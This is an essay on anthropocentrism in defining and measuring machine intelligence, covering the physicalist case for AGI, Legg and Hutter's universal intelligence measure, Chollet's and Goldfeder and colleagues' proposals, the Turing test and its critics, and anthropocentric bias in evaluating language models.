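# Anthropocentrism and the physical limits of intelligence: must machines meet a standard set by human brains?

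## What does it mean to hold machines to a human standard?

In the study of intelligence, anthropocentrism is the habit of treating human intelligence as the standard for all intelligence without justification. The term is especially relevant to the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine that can do, or learn to do, the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. People are the reference point in that definition, and researchers also refer to people when they ask whether such a machine is possible and how much computing it would need.

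The human brain serves as a standard in three ways, which are easy to confuse. First, it can serve as a definition of intelligence. Someone who refuses to call a pocket calculator intelligent, however fast it multiplies, because it can do nothing else that a person can do, is defining intelligence by the human case. Second, the brain is an existence proof. It shows that general intelligence is possible, even to someone who has no idea how the brain works. Third, it is a yardstick for resources. An engineer might estimate how fast a computer must run from how much work a brain's neurons do, much as buyers of early steam engines measured an engine's power in horses.

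The human standard can serve as a definition, an existence proof or a yardstick, and each use can fail without invalidating the others. A definition is a choice about words, which can be good or bad but can't be refuted by experiment. An existence proof needs only one real case, and it shows only that something is possible. The yardstick is what one design happens to need, and a machine built differently might need far more or far less.

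### The brain in the definition of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" has involved a comparison with the human brain from the start. Mark Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about the arms race that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might set off. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human intelligence.

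Gubrud's definition compares machines with the brain in complexity and speed, which are physical resources, and in the jobs they can do. Neither comparison requires machines to resemble people. Gubrud allowed that designers might or might not model such systems on the brain, and he did not require them to be "conscious" or to have any ability that their work did not call for. They had to be able to replace a brain in running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. He also did not expect machines to stay at the human level. A computer that reasoned as well as a person would do so without tiring and with direct access to databases and fast arithmetic, and its owners could copy it without a twenty-year education. He thought AI would probably develop through forms only roughly like us, "bypassing human equivalence".

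Gubrud chose his standard because he wanted to know when a war machine could run without people, who get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. The work people do is the right measure for that question. The comparison becomes anthropocentric when someone applies it to intelligence in general without giving such a reason.

AI researchers seem to have come up with the term “AGI” independently of Gubrud. Ben Goertzel, who did much to spread it, recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that his former employee Shane Legg came up with it, that it became the title of a book in 2005, and that he heard of Gubrud's article only some years later.

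Definitions of AGI still rely on the human comparison. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify AI systems, describes a 2023 scale of AGI levels on which a level 1 system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled human. A rival scale from 2025 grades breadth instead of skill, and its top level covers the entire range of human cognitive tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that definitions of AGI as matching or exceeding human performance don't specify which humans they mean, so anyone who wants to claim success can pick a favourable comparison group without saying so. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that a definition with humanity as its only goal is not general.

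### The physicalist argument

The case that machines could match people, or pass them, usually starts from physics. In full it runs like this:

1. A physical system, the human brain, produces human intelligence.
2. No known physical law reserves intelligence for that system.
3. Other physical systems could therefore have it.
4. The human level of intelligence is a product of evolution, and is neither a minimum nor a maximum.
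5. AGI is therefore feasible.

Step 1 draws on physicalism, the view that everything about minds, including intelligence, is physical or follows from physical facts, but it does not need all of that view. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defends a version of step 1 on the grounds that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a machine, a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact according to them. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but it would take a much stronger dualism to block step 1. On that stronger view, something non-physical steers the brain's behaviour in a way that no one could emulate or build. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

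Chalmers's position is coherent because intelligence and consciousness are different things. In his argument, intelligence is the ability to do things such as solve problems, learn, plan and use knowledge. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain from a burn or tasting coffee. He stipulates that he will measure intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. Alan Turing's 1950 test, which judges a machine by its typed conversation, rests on a similar choice. Chalmers reasons that a machine with superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not it felt anything. But anyone who thinks that real intelligence requires understanding or experience can accept all five steps of his argument and still say that the resulting machine is not intelligent in the sense they care about.

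Steps 2 and 3 move from brains to other substrates. A process's substrate is the physical material and mechanism in which it runs, such as neurons or silicon chips. The absence of known laws against intelligent silicon does not prove that silicon can be intelligent, since there may be obstacles that nobody has found. To support the move from brains to silicon, philosophers often use functionalism, which identifies a mental state by what it does, and multiple realisability, the thesis that one kind of mental state can occur in different substrates. Another argument for the move comes from computer science.

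### Algorithms and universal computers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* roughly defines an algorithm as an explicit, step-by-step procedure for answering a question or solving a problem. Long division is an example. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device that only follows such procedures. It has a tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of internal state and scanned symbol, the table specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

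*Turing Machines*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a machine that adds two numbers. To add 3 and 4, the operator writes 3 as four 1s and 4 as five 1s, with a 0 between them. Each number gets one extra 1 so that zero also has a mark. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right to the 0, changes it to a 1, then returns to the left end and erases another 1. This leaves eight 1s, which represent 7. The rules don't refer to numbers or addition, and they don't depend on a tape. According to the entry, talk of a tape and a head helps the imagination but plays no important role in the definition. A chip or a clerk with a pencil could follow the same rules.

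The rules of any Turing machine can be written as a finite list of symbols. A second machine with the right rules can read any such list from its tape and carry it out. This second machine is a universal computer, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A laptop is a universal computer, except that its memory is limited. Most computer scientists also accept the Church-Turing thesis, which says that for every problem anyone can compute, there is a Turing machine that computes it.

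That thesis is about computation and by itself implies nothing about brains. The physicist David Deutsch (2012), in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, connects the two with a stronger claim. He argues that, by the universality of computation, some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate whatever the laws of physics require physical objects to do, in as fine a detail as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. Brains are physical objects, so if Deutsch is right, a computer can in principle do what a brain does, and step 3 holds even though no one knows how brains do it. He concludes that AGI "must be possible". This is a much stronger claim than that nothing prohibits AGI, and it is therefore easier to attack, because a single brain process that no program could emulate would refute it.

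### A public statement of the argument

In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in one sentence that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" so that they perform more advanced computations than the particles in human brains do. Most of the article, which appeared in *The Independent* while a film about a superhuman machine was in cinemas, is a warning that too few people were working on the risks.

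This is step 2 almost word for word. It also comes close to stating step 3, and the phrase "more advanced" includes half of step 4, that the brain is not a maximum. But the sentence is about computations, so applying it to intelligence requires assuming that intelligence is a kind of computation, or at least that better computation would bring more intelligence. Hawking and colleagues also go too far when they introduce the point by saying that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved". Chalmers more carefully says that relativity and quantum mechanics do set limits, as would a finite supply of energy, but that human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near them.

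Evolution only partly supports the rest of step 4. A process without foresight does not necessarily produce something short of the best possible, but it would be surprising if the product were exactly at the limit. An opponent could reply that humans are at a local maximum, a point from which no easy path leads to anything more intelligent. Chalmers discusses this reply and finds it not very plausible to begin with, though he has no proof against it.

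Whether human level is a minimum also depends on what the minimum is for. A machine that falls short of people at most tasks cannot be an AGI on the usual definition, but it could still be intelligent to some degree. Chalmers points out that a machine well below human level might in principle start a chain of improvements if it were good at designing its successors. These comparisons assume a single scale with people at one point on it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), drawing on the long dispute over how to measure human intelligence, concludes that the human level is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". The argument survives that criticism if it is narrowed to the claim that, for any given ability, there is no general reason to expect the human amount to be the least or the most that a physical system can have.

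### Why "possible" does not yield "feasible"

Something is possible in principle if the laws of nature and logic allow it, and feasible if people can achieve it with knowledge, resources and time they can realistically obtain. No known law of physics rules out a bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland, but that doesn't make one feasible. In computing, a Turing machine has unlimited memory and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some functions it can compute may never be computable in practice, because they may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

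Step 5 therefore does not follow from steps 1 to 4. It needs further premises: that people can find an organisation of matter that yields general intelligence, that they can afford the hardware and energy to run it, and that nothing stops them before they finish. The brain as an existence proof supports none of these. It can help us estimate the hardware needed, but Chalmers thought in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck was software, the discovery of the right algorithms. Deutsch was certain that AGI is possible, but wrote that no one in 2012 was any better at programming one than Turing would have been. Even if the field has advanced since then, step 5 still needs the further premises.

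Chalmers states the missing premise in an argument of his own. He argues that the brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that if we emulate it, there will be AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. "Before long" means within centuries, and defeaters include disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate prevention. The argument depends almost entirely on the premise about capacity. He supports that premise partly with the claim that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes, which again concerns what is possible in principle. He also cites the record of science, which has steadily improved both our understanding of biological machines and our ability to simulate them, and only this record bears on what people will manage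 to do.

Chalmers also argues from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument bears more directly on feasibility than steps 1 to 4 do, because it compares two ways of making intelligence. It assumes that people can reproduce whatever made evolution succeed, and Chalmers concedes that this might have been an enormously complex history or an enormous amount of luck. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at better than even, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. Steps 1 to 4 can't support an estimate like this, because their truth doesn't depend on when, or whether, anyone builds such a machine.

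## Is there a principled reason to define intelligence by the human case?

The physicalist argument is about what machines could do, but it leaves open which of those abilities would make a machine intelligent. If the human case is a poor guide to that, it should be possible to define intelligence without referring to people. Shane Legg, whom Goertzel credits with the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter, a machine learning theorist, made the best-known attempt in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reviewed experts' definitions of human intelligence and kept what could apply to any system, namely the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into an equation meant to apply equally to a person, a fly or a chatbot.

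### Universal intelligence

The equation describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the winnings are the reward. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and guess differently.

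The universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a particular universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. An agent scores highly by collecting a lot of reward in many environments. Environments with shorter descriptions count more, because each extra bit halves the weight.

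Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They give the example of an intelligence test question, "What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8?" The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Because simple environments get extra weight, an agent who bets on the simple rule does well on average.

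*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A human standard can also come back in through the number sequence, because part of Legg and Hutter's evidence that 10 is the intelligent answer is that the people who write intelligence tests mark it as correct.

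Even so, the equation ranks some systems sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if the rules had changed. A crude program that records in a table which actions led to reward after which observations would outscore Deep Blue. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

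No one can build AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. For the same reason, Υ can only be approximated, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how people would score on Υ. Much of the brain is specialised for input from the human senses, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

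### The reference machine

Legg and Hutter claim that universal intelligence is "in no way anthropocentric", and the equation has no term for people. But it does include a reference machine, which someone has to choose. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B, and the reference machine could be either of two universal computers, U and W.

| Environment | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | K on U (weight) | K on W (weight) |
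|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 (1/2) | 1 (1/2) |
| Maze | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 (1/4) | 3 (1/8) |
| Card game | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 (1/8) | 4 (1/16) |

With U as the reference machine, A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125 and B scores 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5875, so B ranks as more intelligent. With W, A scores about 0.481 and B about 0.419, so A ranks as more intelligent. The ranking reverses, though neither agent has changed, because describing the maze and the card game takes one more bit on W than on U, much as a task can take a longer program in one programming language than in another.

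For many uses of Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal computer can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program. But in the equation for Υ, K is an exponent, so a fixed change in bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by a fixed factor. A ten-bit translation program can change the weight by a factor of as much as 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as everyone used simple reference machines.

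Eight years later, Hutter helped to show how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, begin with AIXI, which has the highest possible score on its own reference machine. If AIXI's first action is "left", for example, there is a computable environment that gives no further reward to any agent that starts with "left" and full reward forever to any other agent. On a reference machine that puts almost all the weight on this environment, the same AIXI scores close to 0, and an agent that starts with "right" scores close to 1. By a related construction, any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". The choice of reference machine also affects learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*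 (2025) notes that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but that a bad weighting can prevent this.

A defender could reply that nobody would choose such machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but no one has managed to say which machines are natural. One attempt to find a preferred set compared how easily universal machines simulate one another, and it failed. Another proposal admits only machines that need a short translation program to and from some agreed machine, but someone still has to choose the agreed machine. The problem may be limited in practice, since Legg and Hutter found that the order of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to the choice among natural machines, although "natural" here still means what looks natural to computer scientists.

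*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a prototype of a universal test that gave the same exercises to people and to standard learning programs, with an interface suited to each. The people did not clearly outperform the programs. Possible explanations include the narrow class of environments, the simplicity of the patterns and the absence of social behaviour. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took the result as a sign that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. That conclusion is reasonable only to someone who already believes that people are more intelligent than those programs, so the designers were using people to check a definition of intelligence that made no reference to them.

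### The No Free Lunch theorem

The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to pose another problem for any universal measure of intelligence. It states that any two optimisation algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems.

For example, suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. The rule "repeat the digit you just saw" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, which are four of the eight possible strings. The rule "guess the other digit" is right for the remaining four. Every other fixed rule also gets four right, because each opening pair has two continuations and a guess can match only one of them. One rule is better than another only if some strings turn up more often than others. Repeating works better, for instance, when long runs of the same digit are common.

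Some critics have concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution, in which every problem is equally likely, and that their weights are not uniform. The actual world isn't uniform either, since, as François Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), its particular laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. So although the theorem rules out a learner that needs no assumptions about the world it is in, it doesn't rule out AGI, or even a machine that beats people at everything people do.

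*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a practical example. AIXI starts without any knowledge of Earth, and nobody would want to ride in a car it drove. Google's self-driving system starts with knowledge about roads and would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Which is better depends on what it is for. This doesn't favour the human case, because the assumptions that suit human life are only one set among many.

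*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, attacks the idea of general intelligence. It also uses the theorem, to dismiss any definition that covers everything computable, and makes the same point in terms of energy. If an agent divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero.

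But the theorem doesn't establish that argument, which is about how to divide limited effort. The argument relies on the assumption that effort spent on one task is lost to the others, whereas someone who learns arithmetic can use it in bookkeeping, navigation and cooking. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves note that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, though it can do harm when they compete. Υ also doesn't require equal effort everywhere, since very complex environments have almost no weight, and a scale can be useful even if nobody can reach the top of it.

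### Chollet's case for a human scope

Chollet accepts that intelligence has no universal form and concludes that researchers should measure it by the human case. He first distinguishes intelligence from skill. A programmer who writes a program to solve one type of intelligence-test question shows her own intelligence, but the program has none. Training data can also produce skill without intelligence. OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play, beat top players, but within days of its public release, non-champions had found strategies that reliably defeated it.

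For this reason Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some scope of tasks. The definition takes into account the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how much the new tasks differ from those it has already seen. If two players start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar set of games for the same number of hours, the one who ends up playing better is more intelligent. The ARC-AGI tests are based on this idea. The latest version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), compares how many actions machines and people need to solve an environment they have never seen. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

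Someone has to choose the "scope of tasks", and Chollet chooses human ones. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who do well on a test of running, swimming or throwing probably tend to do well on the others, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. But a very fit person would still die on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people can learn the piano and linear algebra, for which evolution never prepared them, but fail at most conceivable tasks.

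Some of these failures are on tasks similar to ones that people do well. People are good at finding a short route that visits every point on a map with a small number of points. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules, which is to build the route by adding faraway points. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, are worse at it in three, and effectively cannot do it in four.

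Chollet argues that any measure of intelligence needs a definite scope, that no scope is inherently better than another, and that the human scope is the only one researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". He also thinks that, for a fair comparison, machines and people should start from the same human priors, meaning the basic knowledge people seem to be born with about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

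The trouble with the reference machine supports the claim that a measure of intelligence needs a scope. The claim that only the human scope is available is weaker, partly because a "human" scope can mean either the tasks people can do or the tasks that matter to them. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence matters a great deal to people, and researchers had no trouble measuring how well the AI system AlphaFold does it, which is far better than people can unaided. Psychologists who study animals also measure abilities outside the human range of interests, such as how well ants remember the patterns of a route back to food. So a test's scope doesn't have to match what people can do, although people will always have to understand the test well enough to score it.

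### Is human generality a circular idea?

Goldfeder and colleagues object that people call themselves general only because they have defined generality in human terms. Some writers cite the wide range of things an educated adult can do, others the human ability to specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that in both cases the tasks that count come from human life, so humans naturally do well at them.

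Part of the evidence is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people, such as walking, are hard for computers, while tasks that are hard for people, such as playing chess, are easy for computers. Goldfeder and colleagues explain it by evolution, which made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive. If so, the effort a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how hard the task is for other systems. Someone who ranked tasks by human effort would have expected machines to walk well long before they played good chess.

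The paper's other example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Ordinary computers now play much better than he does, and Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he "is not objectively good at chess", only good for a human. The example shows that people are far from the top at chess, but it doesn't measure how many things they can learn. A person who plays chess badly may still cook, drive, speak two languages and pick up a new card game in an evening. Comparing Carlsen with computers is also no more objective than comparing him with people, because it only replaces one comparison group with another.

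The charge of circularity succeeds against the claim that human intelligence is general. If "general" means "able to do what people can do", then people are general by definition, and calling them general adds nothing to what we know about them. But a researcher can define AGI by the human range of abilities without claiming that this range is general in any other sense. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that the name of a field's goal matters, because believing that humans are general has led people to make imitating humans the goal. That is a good reason to choose another name, but it doesn't show that the human range is the wrong thing to aim for.

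They also claim that people can't adapt at a high level to many tasks outside the range that mattered in evolution. Chollet's examples of the piano and linear algebra suggest that people can adapt to tasks well outside that range, though far from all of them.

### General in the Turing-machine sense

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the objection is that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This does not require the brain to do well in every environment.

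Goldfeder and colleagues answer that it is far from obvious that brains have this property, even approximately. Even if they do, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots."

People can compute only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, but this doesn't show that they are narrow compared with anything else, because every physical system also falls far short of computing them all. A function that takes ten yes-or-no inputs and returns a yes or a no is a list of 1,024 answers, and there are 2^1024 such lists, or about 10^308. With a hundred inputs, a single list has about 10^30 entries, and neither a brain nor a computer could store an arbitrary one.

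Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness of making too many things general. A laptop with an empty disk is general in the same sense, but no one would call it intelligent. A universal machine could run the right program if it had one, but to learn, it must find that program from experience. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that this requires assumptions that suit the problem. Even if a brain can follow any set of rules with pencil and paper, it may not have been able to discover them.

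People care about something between these extremes, namely the range of things a system can learn to do with realistic amounts of time, memory and data, and how quickly it learns them. This ability is a matter of degree, as Chollet also holds, and people may well have a great deal of it but not all of it.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure SAI by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this resembles Chollet's definition, but they reject his view that progress should be measured against human intelligence. They expect the best systems to be specialists, and say that different systems should handle protein folding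 and laundry folding.

The proposal doesn't assume that valuable intelligence must resemble human intelligence, but it still depends on people. Half of the definition is beating humans at human tasks. The other half depends on utility, which the paper doesn't define. It mentions economic value and societal agreement as possible readings, and both are human judgements.

Goldfeder and colleagues consider the exact definition of utility largely irrelevant to their argument. This is hard to accept, because they also require a good definition to come with a clear way to measure progress. Suppose one system learns laboratory techniques in a day and languages in a year, and another does the reverse. We can't tell from learning speed which is closer to SAI until someone says how much each skill is worth. The same problem arose with agents A and B, except that the weights there came from a reference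 machine and here they come from utility.

### What a choice of tasks can justify

A ranking of agents always depends on which environments it includes and how much weight it gives each one. One agent would rank above another whatever the weights if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently at some point, there is a computable environment that leads up to that point and then gives full reward forever for doing what one of them does and nothing for doing anything else. Such an environment exists for either agent, so neither does at least as well as the other everywhere.

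A purpose can settle that choice, as it did for Gubrud. A company that wants to know which of its staff a machine could replace should test the machine on their work, but a laboratory looking for new drugs has no reason to test whether its software can hold a conversation. Even a definition limited to human abilities requires a decision about how much weight each ability gets. Depending on those weights, a machine that reasons brilliantly but remembers nothing from one day to the next may rank above or below one that reasons poorly and remembers well.

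Another possible reason for the human standard is that people are the only clear example of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this argument to Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition of AGI refers to the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A single example is a sensible place to start, and Legg and Hutter also started from definitions of human intelligence. But one example can't show which of its features are essential, so someone who had only seen birds fly might think that flight requires feathers.

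Suppose engineers built a machine that quickly learned to solve any packing puzzle in four or more dimensions but was hopeless in two and three. It would score close to zero on a scale made up of the puzzles people can solve. That score would be useful to a removal firm, which packs in three dimensions. But concluding that the machine had no intelligence at all would require a reason, beyond the firm's needs, to count ability in two and three dimensions but not in four or more.

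Chollet remarks that people wouldn't perceive a system as intelligent if its abilities had no overlap with their own, and that they tend to overlook intelligence in behaviour they can't relate to, such as the camouflage of an octopus. He also says explicitly that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and have value. He gives a reason for limiting his scope to human-like intelligence, so his standard isn't anthropocentric in the sense of being unjustified. But the reason concerns what researchers can measure and want to build, and it doesn't justify denying intelligence to a system that falls outside their tests.

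## Do tests based on human performance measure machines fairly?

Most tests of machine intelligence compare a machine with people. The most famous is the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked how often the interrogator would be wrong if a machine took the man's place. In the version most people now have in mind, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person.

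Players in Turing's imitation game communicate by typing, so their looks and voices don't count. Turing didn't want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. But a machine can still lose because it thinks differently from a person. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a machine that answered correctly at once would have revealed that it wasn't human.

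Turing recognised that his imitation game might be unfair to machines. He wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly too, because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. Machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine can play the game well anyway. So on his own account, the test can count in a machine's favour but not against it.

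### French's seagulls

The psychologist Robert French agreed that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent. But in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he argued that the test is almost useless in practice, because only something with human experience could pass it. He imagined a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight, but each definition also covers something they don't count as flying: a thrown pebble moves through the air, a balloon stays up for hours, and a penguin has wings and feathers. So they decide to track a seagull and an inventor's machine on two radar screens, and to certify that the machine flies if they can never tell which is which.

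Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail this test, as would nearly everything else that flies. The test is therefore little help to anyone who wants to know what flies, even though the philosophers can truthfully say that failing it doesn't prove that something can't fly.

French supported the comparison with questions about unconscious associations. The interrogator might ask both candidates to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" as the name a child gives a teddy bear. Most people would hate the cereal's name and find the bear's rather sweet, perhaps because it suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". An interrogator who had polled people the day before could pick out the candidate whose ratings were closer to the poll's average. French thought a machine could match those ratings only if it had experienced the world as people do.

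Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body could answer such questions using statistical information. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of text, make this reply more plausible than it was in 2001, since people's writing contains many of the associations French had in mind. This weakens French's claim about what it takes to pass but not his complaint about what the test measures, because a machine that knew nothing of English-speaking childhoods would still lose marks over Flugly, whatever else it could do. Ten years after his seagull example, French (2000) still called the test "too hard and too anthropocentric".

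### Two ways to underrate a machine

Few researchers now use the Turing test as their main measure, but the same difficulty affects more specialised tests. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes two ways of underrating LLMs. Both depend on a distinction between performance, which is how well a system does on a task, and competence, which is its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. When an LLM does well, researchers readily suspect that it did so without competence, like a student who cheats. But when it does badly, Millière and Rathkopf say, researchers almost never look for something that kept it from showing its competence, as panic can do to a student.

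The first bias they describe is auxiliary oversight, the assumption that an LLM that fails a test of some ability must lack that ability. The model may have failed because of some other demand of the test. Hu and Frank (2024) used two methods to test whether language models are sensitive to grammar. One was to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better. The other was to check which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The two methods gave different results, and models often did better on the second. Hu and Frank concluded that answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from being sensitive to it, much as a fluent speaker may follow a rule without being able to explain it.

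The second case concerns nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man beside the cars holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer nouns. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people handled difficult examples better than language models did. But the comparison was unfair, because the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received the test sentences with no preparation, as Lampinen (2023) noticed. When he reran the test with a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had been given.

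The third case is harder to judge. Webb and colleagues (2023) gave LLMs puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. The models matched or beat the average person. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then shuffled the alphabet. If the new order begins K, D, X, R, B, moving X forward two places gives B. The models' performance dropped, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues (2024) answered that the new puzzles require counting along the list, which LLMs did poorly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

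Millière and Rathkopf side cautiously with Webb. People also have to keep track of places in the shuffled alphabet, but they can look back at it, so the extra demand is easier for them to meet. That could explain the gap. But a defender of Lewis and Mitchell could say that keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy about unfamiliar things, so the models failed at what the test was meant to measure. Human scores can't settle the dispute, because it is about what counts as reasoning by analogy.

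These experiments used models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how well current systems handle grammar or letter puzzles, but their method is less outdated. Millière and Rathkopf also discuss newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users can limit the number of steps, and the same model can fail a problem under a low limit and solve it under a higher one, so a single failure is poor evidence of what the model can't do.

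Anyone who blames a machine's failure on an auxiliary factor has to name the factor and predict what happens when a tester removes it, as Lampinen did. Otherwise they could excuse every failure this way. Looking inside the model can also help. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on modular addition, which works like a clock, so that on a twelve-hour dial 9 plus 5 is 2. At one stage, a tester who saw only the scores would have missed that the network had already formed a general method for such sums, because answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with its performance on new ones.

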